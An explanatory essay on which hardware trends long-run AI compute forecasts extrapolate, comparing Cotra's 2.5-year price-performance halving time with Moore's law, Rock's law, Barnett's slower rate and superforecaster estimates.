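# Which hardware trends long-run compute forecasts assume will continue, and whether the choices are consistent

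## How compute forecasts use exponential trends

A long-run compute forecast estimates how much calculation people will be able to buy ten, thirty or fifty years from now. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps a machine does per second. The main users of these forecasts are people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI). They estimate roughly how many FLOP it would take to train a system with a given ability, then estimate when somebody could afford that many.

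Long-run compute forecasts extend trends from the history of the chip industry. They most often extend price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, for example, extends this trend for decades. The industry has other roughly exponential trends that forecasters mostly don't extend, such as the rising price of a fab, the factory that makes the chips.

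### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double, stays the same however large the quantity becomes. If the doubling time is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. For example, a quantity that grows 32% a year doubles every 2.5 years, so it grows fourfold in five years and 16-fold in ten. A quantity that shrinks, such as the cost of a calculation, has a halving time instead.

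On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity with a constant growth rate rises the same distance on this axis every year, forming a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

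An exponential trend is easy to extend because it forms a straight line on a semi-log plot. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, used five data points to extend such a line ten years ahead. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) joked that people called nearly any straight line on semi-log paper "Moore's Law" if it had something to do with semiconductors.

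### Dollars times FLOP per dollar

Nearly every compute forecast rests on one identity:

affordable compute (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Training compute is by definition spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so forecasters can disagree only about how each factor will grow. Because the factors multiply, so do their yearly growth multiples. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures since 2020. The match is rough because the periods don't line up exactly. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

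Spending on AI compute can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the total compute spending of Anthropic, a leading AI company, at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold annually. After six more years at that pace, its spending would reach about $160 trillion a year, more than the world now produces in a year. Long-run forecasts therefore usually include a spending ceiling, often a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Once spending reaches that share, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and an economy that grows 3% a year becomes a little over four times as large in 50 years. Any further growth in compute over a 50-year forecast has to come from getting more FLOP per dollar.

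Price-performance is measured in two units that are easy to confuse. Hardware data usually give FLOP/s per dollar, a chip's speed divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, divides peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by the inflation-adjusted purchase price, and leaves out electricity and cooling. The identity uses FLOP per dollar, which counts total operations, so a forecaster must also assume how long the chip will run and at what fraction of its peak speed. A chip that has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, costs $30,000 and runs for three years at a third of that speed performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding electricity. The two measures grow at the same rate if chip lifetimes and rates of use stay the same from one generation to the next.

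### What the assumed rate does over 50 years

Small disagreements about the doubling time hardly matter over a few years. Over 50 years they swamp almost everything else in the forecast.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 32% | 16-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 3.5 years | 22% | 7-fold | about 20,000-fold |
| 4.1 years | 18% | 5-fold | about 4,700-fold |
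| 20 years | 3.5% | 1.4-fold | about 6-fold |

After a decade, a forecast that assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years and one that assumes 3.5 years differ by a factor of about two, which is well within the error of most estimates. After five decades they differ by a factor of about 50. A millionfold gain takes 50 years at a 2.5-year doubling time, the fastest in the table, and 70 years at 3.5, so a one-year difference in doubling time can move a forecast date by two decades. The same gain takes 82 years at a doubling time of 4.1 years and 400 years at 20.

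Measurement error compounds in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. That interval is reasonable for three years of data, but extrapolating its two ends over 50 years gives results that differ by a factor of about 16,000.

### Moore's law and Rock's law

Debates about long-run compute forecasts often cite two rules of thumb about chips, one about the industry's output and one about its costs.

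Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, chiefly transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had doubled roughly every year. That number was then about 50, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revised the rate to a doubling about every two years, which is what people now mean by Moore's law.

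Moore arrived at the change by breaking his trend into its sources. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mostly removing wasted space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and he thought cleverness might yield only one more factor of four, so growth had to slow.

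The two-year doubling in transistor counts has held up well. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor went from 2,308 transistors in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore disowned the popular version, in which the doubling takes 18 months. He traced it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who had combined more transistors with faster ones to get a figure for computer performance. Over 50 years, the 18-month version gives a result about 300 times larger than the two-year version.

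Under Rock's law, the cost of building a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. The law is named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped launch Intel, and some writers call it Moore's second law. Sources differ on which costs it covers. The Computer History Museum's *An evening with legendary venture capitalist Arthur Rock* (2007) applies it to capital equipment, Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, to semiconductor tools, and The Chip Letter to the whole plant, which is the sense that matters for forecasts. In 1995 Moore reported that fabs then under construction would cost over $2 billion each, and that work on a $3 billion fab would start by 1998. In November 2025 the economics blog Conversable Economist put the cost of a single advanced fab at more than $10 billion. Rock's law is much looser than Moore's law because nobody derived the four-year figure from a careful series of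 fab costs.

### Why transistor count is not price-performance

People who train AI models care about how much computation they can buy per dollar, which depends on several factors besides transistors.

One such trend is the cost of making each transistor. For decades chipmakers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon about level, so fitting in twice as many transistors halved the cost of each. That had stopped being true by 2015, when the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* for IEEE Spectrum. By Mack's figures, the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year over the previous decade, while the cost per unit area had risen by about 10% a year. At those rates, density doubled every 2.4 years, but the cost of a transistor took about 3.6 years to halve. Over 50 years, the growth factor for transistors per square centimetre would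 be more than 100 times that for transistors per dollar, even though both describe the same chips.

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, an effect engineers call Dennard scaling. When that broke down, fitting more transistors on a chip no longer meant that each one was faster, so designers had to find other uses for the extra transistors, such as putting several processors on one chip.

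Price-performance can also grow faster than transistor count, because chip designers can devote more of the chip to the operations AI needs, or do the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which takes less circuitry. How much of this counts as progress depends on the measure. Our World in Data measures only 32-bit arithmetic, which modern AI training mostly avoids. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so its figures are in bit-operations per second per dollar, not FLOP/s.

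Price-performance also depends on the seller's margin. Most AI hardware spending goes to Nvidia, whose prices include a large margin. Epoch AI prices Google's in-house chips at close to what Google pays to have them made, and one of them delivers more than twice the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025. Part of that gap comes from pricing rather than engineering. A change in competition could therefore alter the price-performance trend even if manufacturing capabilities stayed the same.

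Transistor counts per chip now also depend on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors, but HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) describes it as two pieces of silicon joined together. Treating it as two chips instead of one halves the count per chip, a difference equal to one doubling under Moore's law.

### The exponentials on offer

Lithography tools, the machines that print patterns onto silicon, have also risen in price. Moore recalled that when Intel set up its first factory in 1968, almost any piece of production equipment cost about $12,000. By the late 1990s he expected a production tool to cost $12 million, which is a doubling about every three years. The newest lithography machine that The Chip Letter describes, which Intel received around the end of 2023, reportedly cost $275 million, so the doubling time since the late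 1990s has been nearer six years, before adjusting for inflation. The industry's research effort has also grown, because later gains in transistor density took more people and money.

| Trend | Doubling time | Do long-run forecasts usually extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2.03 years, 1971–2021 (Our World in Data) | Sometimes, as a stand-in for price-performance |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.7 years, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | Yes, for decades, often at a slower rate |
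| Cost of a leading-edge fab | 4 years, by Rock's law | No |
| Price of a lithography tool | About 3 years to the late 1990s, about 6 since (Moore; The Chip Letter) | No |
| Research effort on chips | Rising, at a rate that depends on what one counts as research | Rarely |
| Spending on AI training | About 7 months (Epoch AI) | Only up to a ceiling |

Forecasters mostly extend trends in what buyers get, such as price-performance, and mostly leave out trends in what the industry pays to deliver it. The two are linked, because more expensive fabs and tools and additional researchers produced the denser chips. Extending price-performance for 50 years therefore involves implicit assumptions about all of these. Critics object that fab costs, extended over the same period, would reach sums nobody could pay.

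Moore was already treating the chip industry's exponential trends differently in a 1995 talk. He showed the industry's official roadmap, in which components kept shrinking on the existing trend until 2010, and said he had learned not to predict an insurmountable roadblock. But he ended his chart of tool prices at the 0.18-micron generation, due around 2001, because he had "no faith that simple extrapolation beyond that relates to reality". He extended the industry's revenue trend to show that it could not continue. Chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the same trend they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century.

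He may well have been right in all three cases. But all three trends had been rising exponentially, so he couldn't tell from their shape which one to trust. A forecaster who extends one of them for 50 years and not another needs some other rule for choosing.

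## The case for a steady long-run rate of price-performance

One possible rule is to extend trends that have continued through changes in the underlying technology. Price-performance kept rising as engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes, vacuum tubes with transistors, and separate transistors with integrated circuits. Transistors per chip can't have a similar record, because the count began with the integrated circuit. Forecasters who reason this way think growth in computation per dollar can continue after silicon chips stop improving. They also give the long record a good deal of weight when growth has been slow over the last ten years.

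The main proponents of a steady rate expect price-performance to grow at roughly the same rate for several decades, until it reaches some limit well beyond current chips.

### A century of different machines

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec measured computers by the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy. By his account, mechanical and electromechanical calculators made calculation a thousand times faster than hand methods between 1900 and 1940. From 1940 to 1980, the computation available at a given cost grew another millionfold, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His chart, in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), covers 150 computers.

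The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) drew a similar chart of 49 machines in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starting with the calculating devices of the 1890 US census. He called integrated circuits the fifth "paradigm" of computing. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. A new paradigm then takes over, and the chain of S-curves looks like one continuous exponential. Kurzweil saw Moore's law as the latest S-curve in the chain, so he could predict that it would end by 2019 and still expect computing to keep growing.

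The two charts are not independent evidence. The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, includes Moravec's data.

A larger problem is that the last change of paradigm was about 60 years ago, when integrated circuits took over. All the evidence that price-performance keeps improving through such a change therefore comes from a time when computing was a small industry with cheap equipment. There have also been only four changes. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook way to turn a run of successes into a probability, gives (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83%, for growth continuing through the next change, but it doesn't estimate how fast that growth would be.

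### Why a successor might arrive in time

Moravec replied to sceptics that engineers had wrongly predicted the end of chip progress before, and that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way." In the mid-1970s the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers wrote articles warning about heat, stray radiation, leaking signals and random variation in the small number of impurity atoms that defined each component. Chip progress then sped up. Manufacturers moved to light of shorter wavelength, lowered voltages, and found better insulators and a more precise way to implant impurities. According to Moravec, many of these solutions had existed in research labs for years while production engineers wrote about problems with the methods they already used.

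Companies also have a commercial reason to switch early. Sales of a maturing technology flatten as its market fills up, so a company does better by moving while the next technology is still growing quickly. The industry did something like this in the early 2000s, when clock speeds levelled off at about 3.5 GHz and designers began putting several processors on each chip. Performance kept growing for any program that could run in parallel, as AI training can.

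Kurzweil went further and offered a mechanism. Let V be the calculations per second that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The first version of his model has two assumptions:

V = C₁ × W

dW/dt = C₂ × V

Kurzweil's model assumes that the price-performance of computers, V, is proportional to knowledge, W (V = C₁W). It also assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to V, because engineers use computers to design the next ones (dW/dt = C₂V). Combining the equations gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge and price-performance both grow exponentially at the constant rate C₁C₂. Kurzweil then added spending on computation, N, which multiplies V in the second equation. The growth rate becomes C₁C₂N, so it rises with spending. If spending levelled off, growth in the model would return to a steady exponential.

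Unlike a straight line on a chart, this model gives a reason to expect a steady rate. But the result comes entirely from the assumption that returns never diminish. The model assumes that a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge in year 50 as in year 1, and that each addition to knowledge raises performance by the same amount. If improvements get harder to find, growth slows even with many fast computers.

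The predicted successors have also been slow to arrive. Moravec expected components that exploit quantum interference to start entering ordinary chips about ten years after he wrote. They didn't, and mainstream processors still use silicon transistors. Kurzweil thought the sixth paradigm would obviously be three-dimensional circuits. Chipmakers now stack memory cells in layers, but a commenter from the chip industry described a cost problem with stacking under Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Making a chip takes many passes of the silicon wafer through machines, and nobody has found a way to add layers of transistors without adding passes roughly in proportion. More passes take more machine time and ruin more chips. If each pass has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, about 90% of chips survive ten passes and 37% survive a hundred. So stacking can put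 many more transistors on a chip without improving price-performance much, because each transistor isn't much cheaper.

Moravec's answer on the cost of chip plants has a similar gap. In 1996 journalists were worrying that a new plant would soon cost a prohibitive billion dollars. Moravec replied that less expensive plants could make the same circuits, "if less cheaply and in smaller quantities". Chips would still be made, but each circuit would cost more, so the reply doesn't support a steady rise in FLOP per dollar.

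### How the early extrapolations turned out

Moravec's forecasts have done fairly well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled an extrapolation from the 1980s in which a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, estimated that hardware then cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. At that price $10,000 bought about 3 trillion FLOP/s, so the forecast would be met if prices fell another threefold in the next five to fifteen years. Grace also checked Moravec's 1997 projection, which put the 2015 price at about $1 per billion FLOP/s. That was too low by a factor of three after 18 years, though the conversion from instructions to FLOP/s is rough and the true error could be larger or smaller.

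Kurzweil's forecast did much worse because he concluded that the growth rate was itself increasing, not steady. He found that the doubling time had fallen from three years in the period before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data implies that price-performance would rise about 850-fold between 2008 and 2018. Cotra estimates that it doubled every three to four years in that decade, a gain of only six- to tenfold.

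The part of the argument about acceleration failed. A forecaster can drop it and still claim that growth continues through changes of technology, as Cotra more or less did.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report, often called Bio Anchors, estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. It starts with a range for the compute required, from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, based on comparisons with the human brain, the genome and evolution. To turn this range into dates, Cotra forecast the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and how much anyone would spend.

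For the price of compute, the model uses three numbers. A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years, and growth stops when a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP. These fix the date at which the cap binds:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million ≈ 2^21.25

21.25 doublings × 2.5 years ≈ 53 years

Price-performance grows at a constant rate until about 2078 and then stays flat. The starting value looks reasonable because it is within a factor of three of the roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar that a $30,000 chip can deliver over three years.

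Unlike forecasts that extend the trend without limit, Cotra's has a cap, but growth in the model stays at full speed until it reaches that cap. Real technologies may slow down well before they reach their limits. If, as an illustration, the growth rate fell in proportion to the number of doublings left, with the same starting rate and cap, price-performance would be about a quarter of Cotra's forecast in 2050 and less than 1/200 of it in 2078. A forecaster who accepts a limit of 10^24 therefore still has to justify assuming a steady rate until growth reaches it.

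Cotra gave three reasons for choosing 2.5 years, and Barnett quotes them in full. Cotra presented the number as tentative and invited readers to substitute their own.

Her first reason favours a slower rate. Price-performance had doubled only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018, and she thought this was probably more informative than older data because the recent trend was fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. This is hard to dispute, since a forecaster in 2020 had to predict chips made with the technology of 2020, which was improving more slowly.

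But she argued that faster growth, which she estimated at a doubling every one to two years, had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware paradigm. She didn't think it made sense to extend a slow decade over a period several times as long. Ten years at the slower rate produce about three doublings, and the forecast requires 21. A short record makes the rate uncertain, but doesn't by itself show that the rate will recover. Barnett, who expects the slower rate to persist, calls this a weak argument for fast growth.

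Cotra assumed a fairly modest recovery toward the older rate. Her two ranges have midpoints of 1.5 years for the older doubling time and 3.5 years for the slow decade, which equal 0.67 and 0.29 doublings a year. Her 2.5-year figure equals 0.40 doublings a year. Although 2.5 is exactly halfway between the two midpoints, the growth rate recovers only about 30% of the way from the slow decade to the older rate.

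Her last reason was that a technical adviser had told her Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was substantially more powerful than the V100 it replaced, which might fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, and over three years price-performance grows 2.3-fold with a 2.5-year doubling time and 1.8-fold with a 3.5-year one. Telling these apart requires careful figures for both speed and price, and "more powerful" only covers speed. Part of the gain on AI chips also comes from specialising them for AI, which designers can't repeat indefinitely.

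The adviser may still have been right. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025 is shorter than any Cotra assumed. This is consistent with a recovery, although three years is an even shorter record than the slow decade Cotra chose not to extrapolate.

### Whether the record is exponential at all

All of this assumes a steady long-run rate to return to, which Ilkka Tuomi denied in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). Tuomi checked each popular version of Moore's law against the data and found that none of them held. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The speed of Intel's processors in instructions per second stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. Tuomi thought the law had appeared to hold partly because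 people chose which data to show.

Tuomi's most relevant evidence on price-performance is a survey of how economists measured computer prices. The economists adjust for quality, so a computer that costs the same as last year's but does more counts as cheaper. Tuomi reported that prices fell by mostly 20 to 30% a year up to about 1990, and compared this with the popular claim that the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

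He converted annual price falls to halving times incorrectly. He reported that a price falling 41% a year halves in 24 months, because he treated last year's price as 1.41 times this year's. After a 41% fall, last year's price is 1.69 times this year's, so the halving time is 16 months. The same mistake affects his other figures for desktop computers, which come from the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues.

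| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time Tuomi gave | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

The corrected figures for the late 1990s show a halving time shorter than the 18 months in the rule that Tuomi was using them to refute. But they support his broader complaint, because the halving time fell from 42 months to 16, whereas a steady exponential would have kept it constant.

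Rates of price decline look much steadier over longer periods. In the studies that Tuomi lists, mainframe prices fell 22% a year from 1951 to 1984 by one estimate (a halving time of 2.8 years) and 27% a year from 1953 to 1972 by another (2.2 years). Desktop prices fell about 25% a year over the two decades to 1999 (2.4 years). Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years falls within this range, even though she chose it as a compromise between a faster past and a slower present. Tuomi's own survey is therefore some of the better evidence for a steady rate of about this size.

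This evidence needs some discounting because the studies tracked prices of whole computers, adjusted for memory and disks as well as speed, and none measured FLOP per dollar. Different methods also give very different rates. One study found that personal computer prices fell 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, less than half Berndt's rate for nearly the same years. For processors between 1972 and 1984, two methods in a single study gave falls of 19% and 8.5% a year, or halving times of about three and eight years.

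Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi mostly compared two computers. In 1967 he had used a machine at MIT that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second. He had recently bought one for $2,000 that ran a billion. If Tuomi were right, he said, neither machine could have existed. If the first cost $3 million and he bought the second around 2003, performance per dollar had risen about six-millionfold, a doubling every 1.6 years.

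That impressive average doesn't refute Tuomi, who never denied that computers had improved enormously. Any two points on a rising curve give an average growth rate, whatever happened in between. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, concluded that Tuomi used "exponential" to mean a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil meant something much looser.

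The looser meaning is partly adequate for a long-run forecast, because an average rate still gives a usable estimate over 50 years if fast and slow decades roughly cancel out. But the forecaster has to assume that the future average will match the past one, and an uneven record makes it hard to tell a slow decade from a permanent slowdown.

### The trends that broke

Muehlhauser and Rieber also looked at several computing trends to see which had stayed exponential. Most hadn't.

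Processor clock speeds fell below their earlier trend in 2004, when heat became the limit. Kurzweil's 2005 book used the chip industry's roadmap to project clock speeds to 2016, and actual speeds fell far short. Capacity per chip of DRAM, a computer's main memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 doubling took four years. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar slowed as well. The price of SRAM, the faster memory that processors use for immediately needed data, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard disk capacity per dollar had grown exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while, then stayed fairly flat up to 2014.

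Transistors per chip had kept growing exponentially, but of the trends measured per dollar, only computations per dollar was still on course. If people track several exponential trends, see most of them depart from exponential growth, and then base forecasts on one that hasn't, its good record is partly a result of how they chose it, and it will tend to look more durable than it is.

The main forecasters chose price-performance before clock speed stalled, so the crudest version of this charge doesn't apply to them. Moravec was extrapolating the cost of computing in the 1980s, and Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that speed per unit cost was the most appropriate measure to track. The price-performance trend should also outlast trends that depend on a single method, because engineers can sustain it in several ways. When clock speed stopped rising, for example, designers could add processors instead,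 and a buyer who wants calculations per dollar has no reason to prefer one method over the other.

But a computer needs memory too. Moravec observed that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed at about one megabyte per million instructions per second throughout computing history, because customers found unbalanced machines frustrating. If memory per dollar grows more slowly than calculations per dollar, either computers will have less memory relative to their speed or memory will take up a growing share of the price. A forecast of FLOP per dollar based only on processors would leave out this effect.

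The more serious selection happened earlier, when people chose to study computing. People make this kind of forecast about computing because it had a century of extraordinary growth, which few other technologies did. Tuomi remarked of exponential growth in general that "It usually ends when it starts to matter," and computing matters much more to the world economy now than it did for most of that century.

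### How much depends on the assumption

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model depends mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law continues. If it continues for long enough, then of course somebody will eventually have enough compute for AI, even if the method is as compute-intensive as simulating all of animal evolution.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replied that Moore's law was only one of the model's many background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argued that the model is still useful given those assumptions, because it calculates when the compute will arrive. He added that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption mattered very little. In his account, Cotra was close on FLOP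 per dollar, and her biggest error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve about 30% a year when it improved about 200%.

The comparison with a meteor makes a slowdown in chips seem less likely than it is. A forecaster can ignore meteors because a large one is very unlikely to hit in the next 50 years, whereas a slowdown in chips had arguably begun before Cotra wrote. Given that uncertainty, Cotra should have modeled a range of possible rates instead of a single one.

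Nostalgebraist's version is also a little unfair, because Cotra's model caps hardware progress. Alexander puts the compute used by evolution at 10^45 FLOP. Even at the cap, after 21 doublings, a dollar would buy 10^24 FLOP. Evolution's compute would then cost 10^21 dollars, millions of times what the world now produces in a year, so hardware progress alone would never make it affordable in the model.

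Alexander's reply works best for near dates. Between 2025 and 2030, price-performance grows 4-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years and 2.7-fold if it doubles every 3.5 years, so a forecast of AGI around 2030 barely depends on which rate is right. The choice matters a great deal for Cotra's original median of about 2052, by which time the gains since 2025 would be about 1,800-fold and 210-fold.

It matters even more for claims about the whole century. Barnett quotes Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the report for a wider audience, as concluding that the next century will probably bring "extremely plentiful compute". Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar was close for the first few years, but this is little evidence for Karnofsky's conclusion, because only two of the 21 doublings fall before 2030.

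## The case for the slower recent rate

Some forecasters think the slow decade that Cotra was reluctant to extrapolate is the best guide to the next few decades. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. He expected the price of computation to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits. He took his figure for the previous decade, a halving time of about 3.5 years, from the research organisation Median Group. He expected newer data to show prices falling more slowly because of a shortage of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training.

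Barnett found it hard to imagine engineers suddenly discovering a much faster paradigm after ten years of slowing progress. He gave about a 20% chance that price-performance growth would robustly speed up within 20 years and then keep that pace for another 30, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. If price-performance doubled every 3.5 years for the first 20 of the 53 years before Cotra's cap, it would then have to double every 2.1 years, faster than Cotra assumed, to reach the cap on time.

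The two disagree less about the near future, and by 2040 their rates give results that differ only about threefold. According to a comparison by Rose Hadshar, Cotra thought her price forecast was most solid up to about 2040 and "likely incorrect" after that. Cotra had not read the chip industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts on the question.

Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra used a single number for the halving time, so her final probabilities left out her uncertainty about it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism, which Scott Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Adding that uncertainty makes the forecast later, but it also makes very early dates more likely, as Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, pointed out in a comment on Barnett's post.

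Another commenter under Barnett's post distrusted this kind of extrapolation in general. The commenter wrote that people extended the trend in energy consumption the same way in 1950, and "it failed quite badly." That objection applies to Barnett's rate as well as Cotra's, because a trend with a halving time of 3.5 years is still exponential.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Barnett attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the effect by which transistors became faster and used less power as they shrank.

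A transistor uses energy each time it switches, roughly in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt) times the square of the voltage. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and the capacitance of each falls 1.4-fold. Under Dennard scaling the voltage falls 1.4-fold too, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of

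1.4 × 1.4² ≈ 2.8

The chip then has twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, so it can perform 2.8 times as many switches per second on the same power without running hotter.

In the mid-2000s voltages stopped falling like this, because at very low voltages transistors don't switch off properly and leak current even when idle. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. Twice as many transistors still fit, but running them all at the old speed would produce 1.4 times as much heat.

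If a new generation of chips arrives every two years, and the price and power use of a chip stay constant, performance per dollar doubles every 1.3 years under Dennard scaling and every four years without it. Real chips don't follow these assumptions exactly, but the two figures are close to Cotra's estimates of one to two years for the older trend and three to four for the slow decade.

Cotra's faster rate comes partly from decades in which each generation of chips could run at a lower voltage, and designers can't repeat most of that reduction. This is a better argument for the slower rate than Barnett's, which mentioned only the effect on single-threaded performance, meaning how fast an ordinary processor gets through one sequence of instructions. That measure matters little for AI training, which can split its work across thousands of processors. But parallel chips also give off heat,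 so the limit on lowering voltage affects them too. Anyone who expects the old rate to return needs to explain what will replace the voltage reductions.

Heat doesn't strictly limit price-performance, though. A manufacturer can sell a chip that draws more power, and the buyer then pays more for electricity and cooling. Our World in Data counts only the purchase price, so such a chip looks better by its measure than it would if those costs were included.

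Barnett also cited the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, because the performance of those machines had been growing more slowly. This is weaker evidence, because a supercomputer's total speed depends on how much its owner spent as well as on how much speed each dollar bought. A commenter on his post made a similar objection and added that peak speeds and standard benchmarks don't translate directly into useful AI computation. EleutherAI, a group that trains open AI models, had found that the connections between its chips were the bottleneck in training one of its large models.

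According to Epoch AI (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Performance per dollar, growing 49% a year, accounts for a little over two-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, if the two figures cover similar years. The rest comes from buyers spending more. If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold each quarter would grow much more slowly, even if performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate.

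### What the superforecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced an even slower rate than Barnett's. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. One question asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s from a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

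The question didn't ask for a halving time. Hadshar, working with the institute, inferred one from the median superforecaster prices for 2024 and 2050:

halving time = 26 years ÷ log₂(2024 price ÷ 2050 price)

The resulting halving time was 4.1 years, so the price falls about 80-fold over the 26 years. Hadshar then used this rate in Cotra's model from 2025 to 2100, although the forecasters had given no prices for the second half of the century.

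Each forecaster also gave a low price (the 5th percentile) and a high price (the 95th). The group's median low and high prices imply halving times of 2.6 and 7.5 years, so Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years is slightly shorter than even the superforecasters' shortest. The range is only a rough guide to their uncertainty about the rate, because a forecaster who thinks prices could be low in 2024 or in 2050 doesn't necessarily think they are likely to be low in both years.

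| Forecast | Halving time | Fall in price, 2024–2050 | Year when a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP, from Cotra's 2025 starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2.5 years | about 1,350-fold | 2078 |
| Superforecasters, fast case | 2.6 years | about 1,000-fold | 2080 |
| Barnett | 3.5 years | about 170-fold | 2099 |
| Superforecasters, median | 4.1 years | about 80-fold | 2112 |
| Superforecasters, slow case | 7.5 years | about 11-fold | 2184 |

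With all the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 20% chance that somebody can afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050, down from about 46%. Hardware prices explain only part of the drop, because the superforecasters also expected spending to grow much more slowly. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, compared with Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025.

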